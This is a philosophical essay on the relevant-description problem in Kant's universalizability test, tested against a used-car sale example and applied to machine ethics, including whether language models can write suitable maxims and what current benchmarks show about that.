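On Timmons's view, imagining a world in which everyone hides faults can be useful even if the Formula of Humanity already shows that deceiving Leo counts against the sale. He accepts that people can often reach a justified verdict without this universalizability test. But people tend to make exceptions for themselves, and the test makes this harder because they have to set aside their own interests to apply it. It can also help when relevant features conflict. In the case of the would-be murderer, Timmons puts both the lie and the rescue in the maxim and presumes that this maxim will pass.

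The first use matters for people like Marta, who stand to gain from an exception, but much less for a program that gains nothing from the sale. The second would add something that the list of relevant features doesn't provide, because the list includes both the lie and the rescue but does not settle which should prevail. But universalizing a maxim doesn't measure how much its features matter.

To see this, suppose that people in Marta's town sell 1,000 used cars a year and that 200 sellers have a dangerous fault they could hide. Buyers know only the overall number of hidden faults, and they insist on inspections once it exceeds 50. A maxim of hiding dangerous faults covers 200 sales, so it fails. But Leo is spending the last of his savings, and losing them would leave him less able to pursue his own ends. That seems to bear on his humanity, so Timmons's rule puts it in the maxim. Suppose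 20 of the 200 buyers are in the same position:

| Maxim | Hidden faults per 1,000 sales | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hide a dangerous fault to get the full price | 200 | fails |
| Hide a dangerous fault from someone spending the last of their savings to get the full price | 20 | passes |

Leo's poverty makes the deception worse, but mentioning it in the maxim lets it pass the test. The practice is probably too rare to produce a contradiction in the will either.

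Timmons says that tailoring does not arise on his view because people may add only morally relevant details to a maxim. This rule excludes birthdays but not Leo's savings. Timmons allows in a footnote that complex cases may require testing a series of maxims, so he could also test the broader maxim. But he would then need to explain what follows when one maxim passes and another fails.

### The circularity objection

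Critics can also object that the procedure is circular, because Kant's test is supposed to help us find out what is wrong, yet we seem to need moral knowledge to write the maxim. Timmons and Herman both accept that maxims have moral content before the test begins. Timmons denies that this is a defect, because he thinks the test was never meant to start from morally neutral descriptions or to supply its own account of relevance. Kant's descriptions of his famous examples already have moral content. People come to the test with a presumption that such acts are wrong, and the test either confirms the presumption or helps them see whether special circumstances defeat it.

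This reply is reasonable up to a point, because knowing that a fact is relevant is different from knowing the verdict. A judge can know that a defendant's age is relevant to the sentence without knowing what the sentence should be. But Timmons's list also includes whether a fact counts for or against an action. Lying always counts against an action, so when nothing counts in favour of a lie, the verdict is settled before the universalizability test is applied.

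Timmons's selection rule would be more circular if the Formula of Humanity itself depended on a prior moral verdict, as Marcus George Singer thought it did. In a passage that Timmons quotes, Singer argues that people first decide that an action is wrong and then say that it treats someone merely as a means, rather than reasoning from the second claim to the first. Timmons can avoid some of this criticism because his rule only has to determine whether a fact bears on people's rational capacities, not whether anyone is being used merely as a means. A programmer could therefore apply it without the definitions of means and ends that caused difficulties for Lindner and Bentzen.

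Still, deciding what bears on rational capacities takes moral knowledge. If Leo had paid a little too much for a car with a scratched door, we would need such knowledge to judge whether that interfered with his autonomy enough to belong in the maxim. Timmons's rule plainly violates Berker's condition that a selection rule must not rely on a separate standard of what matters morally. Timmons would presumably reply that this condition is too strict for the universalizability test.

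Timmons may be right, but then the universalizability test is much less useful to a programmer than it first seemed. He calls the test an indicator of what makes an action right or wrong. You can use an indicator like litmus paper without knowing anything about acids, but to use this test, someone must first identify everything about the action that could make it right or wrong.

### Giving up the search for a rule

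Schumski (2017), in *The Problem of Relevant Descriptions and the Scope of Moral Principles*, argues that no account of relevance could do what Kantians want. The argument concerns moral sensibility, the ability to notice what matters in a situation. In outline, it can be reconstructed like this:

1. On the standard assumption, a principle is universal if and only if it holds for every instance of the type of action that it specifies.
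2. If so, the Formula of Universal Law cannot be applied to Marta's sale until someone decides what type of action the sale is.
3. The sale belongs to many types, so Marta needs moral sensibility to recognize the type that matters.
4. If we can explain this sensibility without the formula, it already shows her what matters, and the formula is superfluous.
5. If we need the formula to explain it, she can't have it before she applies the formula.
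6. So, on the standard assumption, nothing can supply what the formula needs without making the formula superfluous.

Timmons would challenge step 4 because he thinks a person can know what matters and still need the test to decide impartially. That seems possible when considerations conflict, but the case of Leo's savings suggests that the test may then give the wrong answer.

Schumski rejects the assumption in step 1. On this view, we should stop looking for a way to recognize relevant features before applying the formula, and treat the formula itself as Kant's account of moral sensibility. The problem then no longer arises.

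It is hard to picture a universal principle that doesn't cover every instance of some type. One possibility, which goes beyond Schumski's argument, is that the formula directs people's attention to the facts their plans depend on. When Marta asks whether she could will that others act as she does, she may notice that her plan works only because Leo doesn't know about the brakes and most sellers are honest. Her plan doesn't depend on Leo's beard or on his spending the last of his savings, so the savings no longer narrow the maxim, and she finds the right description without a list of moral concepts.

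Asking what a plan depends on works well for deception, where the wrongdoer relies on other people's ignorance or honesty. It works less well for the man who plays his trumpet at three in the morning. His plan does not depend on whether his neighbours are asleep, so the question would not draw his attention to them.

Rejecting the standard assumption would also be awkward for programmers, because the formal systems rely on it. Olson's universal laws and Hooker and Kim's formula both state that everyone who meets certain conditions performs a certain kind of act. If Schumski is right, a program that begins by writing such a law already depends on the assumption that creates the problem.

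### The appeal to judgment

Many Kantians would say it is a mistake to expect a selection rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning*, one prominent view is that nobody can codify the considerations relevant to a moral question. In *From Principles to Practice*, O'Neill (2018) maintains that we will never find ethical algorithms and that people need good practical judgment to apply principles to situations. On this view, the lack of an algorithm is no more a defect in Kant's ethics than in medicine or law.

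*On Act-Types and Act-Tokens* (Dunn, 2026) explains Kant's argument for this. Someone who knows a rule must still recognize the cases it applies to. Suppose Marta accepts the rule that sellers must disclose dangerous faults. She still has to recognize that a soft brake pedal is a sign of one. A second rule could define "dangerous fault", but she would then have to recognize the cases that rule applies to, and so on without end. Kant concluded that applying rules takes a talent that people can practise but cannot be taught. For example, a doctor may understand what typhoid is and still fail to diagnose a patient who has it.

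The argument shows that no selection rule could remove every need for judgment, but it doesn't show that a machine couldn't judge. A program also has to classify its input at some point without consulting a further rule, and this stops the regress just as a person's trained judgment does.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, whose work Tsu discusses, argue that there must be a pattern behind our moral judgments. People have limited minds, yet they can apply moral concepts to an unlimited range of new cases. The three philosophers think this would be impossible unless the cases had something in common that people could learn. Tsu replies that people may instead learn prototypes, or typical examples, and judge new cases by their similarity to them, even if no single feature is common to all. Tsu takes this idea from research on networks of neurons, so if it is correct, moral judgment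 could have a mechanism without following strict rules.

O'Neill has another reason for thinking the problem is smaller than it looks. As Dunn reports, O'Neill holds that no particular act exists until someone has done it, so people deciding what to do can reason only about types of act. While Marta is deliberating, there is no sale yet to have an unlimited number of true descriptions, so she doesn't have to consider details such as the length of the handshake. But her brakes are already failing, and she still has to decide whether her plan should mention them.

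Whether the appeal to judgment succeeds depends largely on when the judgment is made. O'Neill (1998), in *Universalism in ethics*, points out that a principle such as "Pay your debts" leaves open how to pay them. Dunn thinks O'Neill and Herman have neglected the judgment used to choose a particular act that carries out a principle. If Marta decides to tell Leo about the brakes, she can phone him or show him the garage's report. She has no rule for choosing between these and doesn't need one, because both would be honest.

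Choosing the maxim comes earlier, and that choice determines the verdict. The sale passes the universalizability test under Marta's description, that she is simply accepting an offer, but fails under Leo's, that she is hiding a dangerous fault. Both can claim to have good judgment, and the test can't settle which of them is right.

The comparison with medicine fails here. A doctor needs judgment to recognize typhoid, but whether the patient has typhoid doesn't depend on that judgment, and a laboratory can check the diagnosis. Timmons's distinction between a procedure and a criterion helps to explain what is missing in Marta's case. Because of Kant's regress, Kantians don't have to provide a complete procedure for recognizing relevant features, but they still need a criterion, an account of what makes a feature relevant, in order to say what good judgment is supposed to get right.

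Defenders of judgment can answer that people often correct one another's descriptions without first agreeing on a criterion. Leo can tell Marta that she has left out the brakes, and it would be foolish of her to reply that brakes don't matter to someone buying a car. Most moral disagreements about descriptions that get resolved are resolved this way. But then Marta corrects her maxim through her argument with Leo, before the universalizability test begins.

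## If one action fits several maxims, is the action permitted?

Suppose Marta tells Leo about the brakes. She might do it because he has a right to know or because she is afraid that he will sue her, and one of these maxims could pass Kant's test while the other fails. A program that advises her needs to determine whether telling him is permitted, and a verdict on a maxim, however well worded, does not settle that by itself.

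### Parfit's egoist

The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Responses* (2017), restates an objection to Kant. He imagines a man whose maxim is "do whatever is best for me." The man keeps his promises and pays his debts to protect his reputation, and he saves a drowning child in the hope of a reward. He could not will his maxim as a universal law, since other people would then cheat him whenever it suited them. If every act on a failing maxim is wrong, he acts wrongly in saving the child. Parfit thinks the rescue has no moral worth but is not contrary to duty.

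The Mixed Maxims Objection concerns maxims that people can act on both rightly and wrongly, as an egoist does when he pays one debt and dodges another. In *Parfit's Mixed Maxim Objection against the Formula of Universal Law Reconsidered*, Hoesch and Sticker (2021) separate several versions of the objection, some of which Kantians can answer. Thomas Pogge and Sven Nyholm, for example, reply that Kant's formula is a test of maxims and does not make an egoist's rescue of someone wrong, only the way he goes about it.

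Parfit anticipated this reply. When the egoist puts on warmer clothes, he acts on the same maxim, and it seems absurd to criticize even the way he does it. Hoesch and Sticker disagree. They imagine him about to take medicine for a cold when someone tells him that another person will die without it. On his maxim, he would take it anyway. He is just lucky never to meet such a person, and if he later became a better man, he might feel remorse for what he had been ready to do. He could still seek rewards, as long as he didn't violate other people's rights to get them. This seems right as a criticism of the man, but calling it wrong for him to put on a coat seems too strong.

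However, if the test assesses only the man's priorities, as this defence claims, it leaves open whether he may pay the debt. Any maxim might turn out to be mixed, so we might learn nothing about acts by testing maxims. Hoesch and Sticker think this is the version of the problem that Kantians have not properly answered. O'Neill sometimes accepts this consequence and treats judgments about acts as "a second and derivative part" of Kant's theory. But when a child is drowning, we care first that somebody rescues her and only then about the rescuer's maxim, and a programmer would presumably do the same.

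Parfit himself would test a description of the act that includes all its morally relevant features, much as under Timmons's rule, instead of a policy like the egoist's. The egoist and a saint would then have the same maxim, something like "when a child is drowning nearby, pull her out", and both rescues would pass. Hoesch and Sticker object that this removes the difference between the two rescuers, which they think ethics should be able to explain.

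### Three bridges

If maxims remain policies, we need a bridge, meaning a rule that turns verdicts on maxims into a verdict on an act. Let M(a) now include every maxim on which somebody could do the act a, whether or not this agent holds it. There are three obvious candidates:

- Actual maxim: a is permitted if the maxim on which the agent does it passes.
- Some maxim: a is permitted if at least one maxim in M(a) passes.
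- All maxims: a is permitted if every maxim in M(a) passes.

We can try them on the egoist's debt and on the false promise from the lending example, where the maxim about needing money failed the universalizability test and the maxim about a fortieth birthday passed.

| Act | Actual maxim | Some maxim | All maxims |
|---|---|---|---|
| The egoist pays a debt to protect his reputation | forbidden (wrong) | permitted | forbidden (wrong) |
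| An honest woman pays a debt to keep her word | permitted | permitted | forbidden (wrong) |
| A borrower who would lie on any day lies on his fortieth birthday | forbidden | permitted (wrong) | forbidden |
| A borrower who would lie only on his fortieth birthday does so | permitted (wrong) | permitted (wrong) | forbidden |

The actual-maxim bridge gives different verdicts on people who do the same thing. It forbids the egoist to pay what he owes, and it lets the second borrower lie because his strange policy is sincere. It is also hard to apply to other people, since Kant thought that nobody can be certain which maxim a person acted on.

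Under the all-maxims bridge, the honest woman may not pay her debt, because paying it also fits an egoist's maxim, which fails the test. Almost any act can serve someone's self-interest, so this bridge forbids almost everything. Its correct verdicts on the two false promises are therefore not evidence in its favor.

The some-maxim bridge gives the correct verdict on both debts but wrongly permits both lies. All its failures come from tailored maxims, so it might work if something excluded them.

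Kant also had a way to judge acts without considering motives. In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, he calls an act legal if it conforms to the law, whatever the agent's reason for doing it. Under his principle for this part of morality, an act is permitted if it is compatible with everyone's freedom under a universal law. The egoist and the honest woman would get the same verdict. This is close to what Wright wanted for machines, but it replaces the test of the agent's maxim instead of connecting that test to acts. Someone would also still have to describe how an act affects other people's freedom.

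### One good maxim is enough

Hoesch and Sticker defend a version of the some-maxim bridge, which they call the Any-Permissible-Maxim Reading. Pogge proposed it and Nyholm worked it out in reply to Parfit. On this reading, the egoist's rescue is permitted because he could have done it simply to save the child, but the maxim he acted on is still impermissible.

Parfit replied that if one passing maxim were enough, everything would be permitted. A thief could adopt the maxim of stealing from any woman dressed in white who is eating strawberries while reading the last page of Spinoza's *Ethics*. He could will this as a law because he would hardly ever meet the situation again, and never as the victim. The theft would then be permitted even if he actually stole out of greed.

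Nyholm answers that maxims are general by definition, so a maxim cannot mention the strawberries. Hoesch and Sticker think that very general maxims create another problem. Suppose a man has promised to lend a friend money for luxuries, but owes the same money to someone in need. His maxim is "keep your promises to friends." If it tacitly excludes cases where something else is at stake, it does not apply here. If it holds without exception, he cannot will it as a law, because he might one day be the unpaid creditor. Most general maxims would fail in one of these two ways, and the bridge would then forbid nearly every act.

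Hoesch and Sticker therefore let maxims be as specific as necessary, as long as they mention *only* morally relevant features. Unlike Parfit, they do not require a maxim to mention all such features, so a maxim can still be a policy that covers many situations. A feature is relevant if it affects what we have reason to want to happen. For example, whether someone is badly off can be relevant, but their skin colour is not. The strawberries are not relevant either, so a maxim cannot mention them, and no maxim that permits the theft is left.

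The restriction sometimes rules out a maxim while leaving the act permitted. Suppose someone resolves to help people in urgent need if helping is easy and the moon orbits the earth. The moon always orbits the earth, so he helps whenever it is easy. Hoesch and Sticker still count his maxim as impermissible because it makes his concern for others depend on the moon's orbit, but he may help, since he could do so on a better maxim.

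One worry is that people could now leave whatever condemns them out of their maxims. For example, a man pointing a gun at someone could leave out the gun and adopt the maxim of moving his finger whenever he feels like it. Hoesch and Sticker answer that this omission makes the maxim so general that it covers every case of moving a finger, including those where the finger is on a trigger, so nobody could will a world in which people act on it.

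Hoesch and Sticker's defence of this answer depends on their test and does not carry over to programs that use a different one. They adopt Parfit's version of the formula, which asks only what people could rationally will. Marta's first maxim was to accept a buyer's offer in order to get money. Hoesch and Sticker could read it as "accept an offer, whatever is wrong with the car", which none of us could will, since we also buy cars. A program that checks only whether the maxim's own goal fails, as Singh's does, would pass the maxim because sellers would still get money. Since one passing maxim is enough, the program would permit the sale.

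Relevant details can cause trouble even on their own test. Leo is spending the last of his savings, and how badly off someone is can be relevant by their definition, so Marta could use the maxim of hiding dangerous faults from buyers in that position. If she is comfortably off, she has little to fear from such a law and might well be able to will it. Timmons found it awkward that two relevant maxims gave different verdicts, but here the action is automatically permitted if one of them passes. Parfit has a better answer because he also changed Kant's question from what each of us could rationally will to what all of us could, and Leo could not will this law. But a program that adopted this change would have to represent what everyone affected has reason to want, which is much more than one agent's maxim.

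The some-maxim bridge also relies on a prior decision about what counts as the same act. We say that the egoist could have paid his debt on a better maxim because we keep the payment fixed and vary his reason. If we treated the false promise the same way, keeping the words "I will repay" fixed and varying the reason for saying them, the bridge would permit the lie, because an honest borrower could say those words on a good maxim. To avoid this, the programmer has to count the intention not to repay as part of the liar's act, but not count the intention to protect his reputation as part of the egoist's. That may be the right way to divide the two cases, but the bridge does not explain why.

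### When is an act required?

A machine must also be able to determine which actions are required. Kahn (2024) points out in *On a Recent Attempt to Derive Positive Duties from Kant’s Formula* that Kant's formula tests whether an act is permissible. An act passes if its maxim has a certain property, and it is not clear how to derive an obligation from this. If the maxim "never help anyone" fails, a person may not act on it, but it does not follow that he must help the woman who has just dropped her shopping.

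O'Neill proposed testing maxims in pairs. Two maxims are contraries if everyone could not follow both, though it is possible that not everyone follows either. *On the Expressive Limits of Kant’s Universalizability Tests* sets out her rules:

- If a maxim passes and its contrary fails, acting on the first is obligatory and acting on the second is forbidden.
- If both pass, acting on either is merely permissible, which means permitted but not required.
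- If both fail, acting on either is again merely permissible.

The last rule looks odd, but O'Neill had in mind pairs of harmless maxims, neither of which could be a law for everyone, such as buying clockwork trains without ever selling them and selling them without ever buying them.

A maxim has many contraries, and they can give different results. "Become a doctor and not an engineer" and its contrary "become an engineer and not a doctor" both pass, so a student may choose either. But the first maxim also has the contrary "become a serial sex offender and neither a doctor nor an engineer," which fails, so becoming a doctor is obligatory. By the same reasoning, so is becoming an engineer. The student is therefore both free and not free to choose, and she is obligated to pursue two careers that she must not combine.

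The rules could instead make a maxim obligatory only if *all* its contraries fail. This removes the contradiction, but a maxim has infinitely many contraries, so nobody could test them all. A computer couldn't either, unless it could prove results about whole families of maxims at once.

In *Deriving Positive Duties from Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, Duindam agrees that the usual argument from a maxim to its opposite fails because, as Allen Wood pointed out, a person might have no policy on the matter. We also cannot test a maxim of merely failing to do something. Duindam compares adopting such a maxim to attempting an unintentional crime.

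Duindam's alternative is to ask whether a rational person could *fail* to will something as a law. The argument for a duty to others runs roughly as follows:

1. Whoever wills an end must also will the necessary means to it, or give up the end.
2. Every agent has the general end that their particular ends succeed.
3. The help of others is a necessary means to some of those ends, since without it nobody would survive infancy.
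4. So no agent can rationally fail to will that everyone adopt other people's happiness as an end.
5. So each of us must adopt it.

Kahn replies that step 4 is ambiguous. If "failing to will" means deliberately declining to have a policy, there is a maxim to test, but the duty does not apply to people who have never considered the policy. If it means not having the policy, the duty applies to everyone, but the argument no longer tests people's maxims, so it does not apply Kant's formula. The second problem seems hard to avoid. Duindam may have found a good argument for helping others, but a program built to test maxims could not produce it without a new rule for people who lack a maxim.

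The duty would also be a duty to have an end. Duindam thinks that a theory like Kant's needs only a duty of this kind, and that an obligation to save a life follows from it when one can easily do so. A machine would still have to work out which acts the end requires in a given situation.

The some-maxim bridge suggests another route, which is to count an act as required if not doing it is forbidden. A passer-by must then rescue a drowning child if no permissible maxim fits walking on. This avoids Wood's point because the passer-by need not hold any maxim himself. But the failure of "never help anyone" rules out only one maxim for walking on. He might be going home to cook dinner, and a program that checked only whether dinner would still get cooked would pass that maxim. To show that the rescue is required, the program would again have to work through an endless list, rejecting every maxim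 on which somebody could walk past.

### What a program has to assume

Singh describes the system as classifying actions, but its axiom applies to maxims. A programmer who enters the agent's own maxim and treats the result as a verdict on the action is using the actual-maxim bridge, and may forbid the egoist to pay his debts.

Singh's definitions may imply something closer to the all-maxims bridge. Suppose a man pays his debts when they are due in order to stand out as the only reliable payer in town. His maxim fails because he would not stand out if everyone paid. But Singh's definition of willing a maxim mentions only the circumstances and the act, so the honest woman who pays her debts when they are due counts as willing his maxim too. If prohibiting a maxim means prohibiting people from willing it, she is not permitted to pay either.

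Olson's logic avoids this problem because it applies "permissible" to an act together with its purpose. Paying Jan back to stand out can be impermissible while paying her back to keep a promise is permissible. A robot that chose its own purposes could pick a permissible pair of act and purpose and act on it without a rule for judging the act alone, but a program would need such a rule if it monitored other people's acts or answered "May I do this?" without being told the purpose.

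Such a program cannot use the actual-maxim bridge, because it does not have the agent's reasons. Under the all-maxims bridge, it would forbid people to pay their debts. So it has to assume the some-maxim bridge, restrict which maxims count, and define what counts as the same act. It can then output "permitted" only after finding one admissible maxim and establishing that no contradiction follows from it, and "forbidden" only after showing that every admissible maxim fails. In practice, it would probably check a finite list that somebody had written, and "forbidden" would mean only that no maxim on the list had passed. If the list contained the egoist's reason for paying a debt but not the honest woman's, the program would forbid both of them to pay.

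## Can a language model write the maxim?

A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it, can list several maxims for an action in seconds. The earlier programs didn't use one, but in 2022 Singh sketched an "ethics engine" that could. It has three parts, of which Singh built only the second. An input parser turns a moral dilemma into a maxim in logical notation, the theorem prover tests the maxim, and an output parser turns the verdict into a prescription for action.

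Singh illustrates the parser's job with a drone that has to decide whether to bomb a weapons factory next to a hospital, where shrapnel would probably hurt civilians. Singh's parser should return the maxim of bombing a factory next to a hospital, when at war, to end the war soon. This maxim includes the hospital but omits the likely harm to the people inside and what the factory makes. A parser could also return an equally accurate maxim of bombing weapons factories that doesn't mention the hospital. Singh thinks choosing between maxims requires knowledge of the social context, and suggests that a machine might choose using heuristics for "moral closeness", a term Singh doesn't define, or might learn maxims through machine learning.

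Even a good parser might not help in the drone case. On the practical reading, the prover checks only whether the war would still end soon if everyone at war did the same. Injured patients have little bearing on that, so including the hospital in the maxim might not change the verdict.

### Sanwoolu's two claims

Sanwoolu (2025) argues in *Kantian deontology for AI* that language models can form maxims that contain the morally important facts, but does not think models are moral agents. A child who tells the truth out of obedience does the right thing without understanding why, and a model could follow the Formula of Universal Law in a similar way.

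The harder objection comes from particularists, who think that what matters morally varies too much with context for general principles to capture. In an example from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, causing someone pain is wrong, but not if it's a legal punishment, unless the person was unjustly convicted. Kant's test doesn't determine which of these facts belong in the maxim. Sanwoolu replies with a claim about Kant and a claim about transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models.

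Sanwoolu claims that, for Kant, practical judgment handles context. Sanwoolu likes that Herman's rules of moral salience can be taught, but doubts that Kant's texts support basing them on the moral law. Sanwoolu relies instead on Dunn and on Vaccarino Bremner, who holds that a rule helps us notice which facts matter and that the facts can make us revise the rule. Suppose someone has promised Toby $5,000 under duress. She starts with the maxim of always keeping promises, notices the duress, revises the maxim to breaking promises made under duress, and tests the new maxim.

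The evidence for this claim is Kant's remark that judgment has to decide how to apply a maxim in particular cases and may provide a further maxim. But he is discussing imperfect duties, and he adds that such questions have no place in his doctrine of right, which covers strict duties. Sanwoolu's own example is a promise, which Sanwoolu treats as a perfect duty. Even if the reading of Kant is correct, the person in the example simply notices the right fact, and the reading doesn't explain why the duress should prompt a revision when the day of the week should not.

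Sanwoolu claims that transformers have something functionally equivalent to practical judgment, and points to self-attention, a mechanism by which a model weighs how much each word in a text bears on the others. For example, "lies" means different things in "Speak no lies" and "He lies down", and the surrounding words determine which meaning applies. Judgment brings a particular case under a general concept, and Sanwoolu thinks the model does much the same when it distinguishes the two meanings.

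Working out what "lies" means in a sentence is very different from writing a maxim. English speakers agree about what the word means in each sentence, so the training text contains plenty of evidence for the right answer. They agree much less about whether a buyer's poverty belongs in a seller's maxim. Good and bad transformers also both use self-attention, so it can't by itself explain why a model would pick the right facts.

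### The inefficient oven

Sanwoolu's only evidence from an actual model is a 2024 conversation with Google's Gemini. Sanwoolu told Gemini that Harry had baked bread in an inefficient oven, asked what Harry's maxim was and whether it could be universalized, and then asked for other possible maxims.

| Maxim Gemini proposed for Harry | Gemini's verdict |
|---|---|
| Use an inefficient oven to bake bread, although it wastes energy | fails |
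| Use whatever appliances are available, however inefficient | probably fails |
| Use this oven because he can't afford a better one | might pass or fail |
| Use this oven just once, while working towards a more sustainable solution | more likely to pass |

Sanwoolu takes the last two as signs of a simulated sensitivity to context, and notes that Gemini often argued from consequences where a Kantian would look for a contradiction in the will. But Sanwoolu never told Gemini that Harry was poor or that he meant to improve. Gemini made those circumstances up, so these maxims could belong to someone in Harry's position but aren't necessarily his. Sanwoolu had also done most of the selecting already, by mentioning the oven's inefficiency and nothing else about Harry's baking. The conversation illustrates the relevant-description problem more than it solves it, since one act received four maxims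 and a range of verdicts, with no rule for choosing among them.

Sanwoolu suggests that models could learn to do better by observing a Kantian agent. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers a person's goals from their behaviour. But the same behaviour fits many maxims. Parfit's egoist and the honest woman both pay their debts, so a program trained only on the payments could not distinguish their maxims. A trainer could label each payment with its maxim, but would need to know how to choose the label. Singh's proposal to learn maxims from data faces the same difficulty.

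### What the experiments measure

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that directly tests whether models can turn a situation into a suitable maxim. The closest is Raisonne's *Do LLMs follow Kantian ethics?*, an undated web article with no named author. The experimenters gave four unnamed models a maxim and told them to imagine everyone acting on it, look for contradictions and give a verdict. The models did well on Kant's own examples, which are very common in their training data. Across 400 borderline prompts, 35% of the responses applied the test and 40% started to apply it but then decided by outcomes. The rest equivocated, refused or did something else. This is weak evidence, and it concerns the later step of applying the test, because the experimenters wrote the maxims.

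Several better-documented experiments test whether models can pick out what matters, a skill that a maxim-writer would need. *MoReBench* (2025) contains 1,000 moral scenarios, each with criteria written by philosophers for judging an analysis of it. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) had models write such criteria for 100 of the scenarios. The lists from three leading models covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the philosophers' criteria, whereas the same models' free-form answers had scored about 70%. The models also raised many points that the philosophers had missed.

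Models are good at identifying considerations, but a maxim has to leave nearly all of them out. A list of 10 to 30 considerations, the usual length in *MoReBench*, is therefore not a maxim. A thorough list for Marta's car sale would surely include that Leo was spending the last of his savings, the detail that let her maxim pass the universalizability test.

Real situations also contain many irrelevant facts. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, wrote 12 new stories with the relevant facts buried among irrelevant ones. Human judges rated three of six models worse than ordinary people at finding the relevant facts, although four of the six had beaten ordinary people on tidier stories from earlier research. All six models date from early 2025 or before.

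Newer models handle distractions much better. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them on 1,000 cases, with and without distractions such as irrelevant details or an unrelated chat history, and compared the lists of relevant features they produced. On a scale where 1 means the same content, each model's average similarity was between 0.80 and 0.86, while lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, often scored no higher than that lower range when distracted. Because it is also a transformer, this result counts against the idea that the architecture supplies the judgment.

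High average similarity is less reassuring for maxims than for lists. Suppose a model lists ten features, and nine have an exact match in its other list. The tenth is somebody's fortieth birthday, and its closest match scores 0.6. The average is (9 × 1 + 0.6) / 10 = 0.96, higher than any model's average in the experiment. Yet adding that birthday to a maxim is enough to make a false promise pass the test. The distractions often changed how many features the models listed, and the researchers can't rule out that some of these changes were moral ones that their measure was too coarse to detect.

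Verdicts seem to be less stable than lists, at least in older models. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They rewrote each one without changing the conflict and gave the versions to four models, including GPT-4.1. Small edits, such as changing the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts. This is about what one would expect from noise, since 4–13% of verdicts changed when the models were given the same text again. Retelling the dispute from a different point of view flipped 24.3%. This is worrying for maxim-writing because Marta's and Leo's accounts of the sale also differ in point of view.

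All these experiments start from a text that somebody has written. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar thinks that spotting the relevant features of short texts "basically seems solved" on his group's test, but adds that whoever summarizes a real situation in under 500 words has already done almost all of that work. Singh's drone would start from camera images instead. Lazar's group has labelled 190 clips of first-person video to study such cases, but has not yet drawn firm conclusions.

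### A test of agreement

Researchers could test maxim-writing directly by describing one action truthfully in several ways and checking whether the model's maxims agree. For Marta's sale, every prompt would contain the same facts, including the garage's warning, her silence, Leo's savings and his beard. Only the opening would change: "Marta accepted an offer for her car", "Marta left the buyer to check the car" or "Marta hid a dangerous fault". The facts have to stay the same because leaving the brakes out of the maxim is a mistake only if the prompt mentioned them.

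The model would write the maxim, and a separate program that received only the maxim would apply Kant's test. If one model did both jobs, it could decide that an action was wrong and adjust the wording until the maxim failed. A model that only wrote the maxim might still slant the wording this way, but at least it wouldn't control the verdict.

Comparing verdicts is simple. If the model just followed the openings, it would return the three maxims from the earlier discussion of Marta. Two of those passed and one failed, so only one of the three pairs of verdicts would agree. Comparing maxims is harder, because two that look alike can cover very different groups of people. The universalized world depends on who acts, so the researchers could describe 100 imaginary sellers and check whether two maxims apply to the same ones. They would also need to compare the maxims' acts and goals.

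| Maxims | Verdicts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| agree | agree | The opening made no difference |
| differ | agree | The opening changed the maxim, but not enough to affect the verdict |
| agree | differ | The program that applies Kant's test is unreliable |
| differ | differ | The opening changed the verdict by changing the maxim |

The researchers would need two controls. The first is to repeat each prompt unchanged, to measure how often the model's answer varies anyway. The second is a version in which Marta tells Leo about the brakes, where the maxim ought to change. Without this second control, a model could get a perfect score by always returning the maxim of accepting a buyer's offer. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their 1,000-case study, where a model that gave the same generic answer to every case would look perfectly stable.

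A model could pass both controls and still choose the wrong features. Suppose that whenever Marta hides the fault, the model writes a maxim of hiding dangerous faults from buyers who are spending the last of their savings. The maxim stays the same whatever the opening, and it changes when she discloses the fault. But this narrow maxim passes Kant's test, so the model approves the sale every time she hides the fault. Agreement from other models would be weak evidence that the maxim is right, since they learn from much of the same text and may make the same mistake.

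To check whether a model had chosen the right features, the researchers would need a correct maxim to compare with its answer, and Kantians would give them different ones. If the garage had wrongly told Marta that her brakes were fine, O'Neill's maxim for the sale would leave out the fault and Timmons's would include it. The researchers could pick one philosopher's rule for choosing features and score the model on how well it follows that rule. With O'Neill's rule, they could state in the story what Marta had in mind, but with Timmons's they would have to decide for themselves which features bear on humanity.

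The agreement test also requires some moral judgment, because someone has to decide which changes to a description shouldn't matter. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) faced this decision in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, where they put short emotional stories before moral questions. They first removed stories about events such as a death in the family, because bereavement could plausibly excuse someone from their usual duties. The remaining unpleasant stories, such as those about a foul smell, made one small model choose the moral option over 30% less often on average in clear-cut cases.
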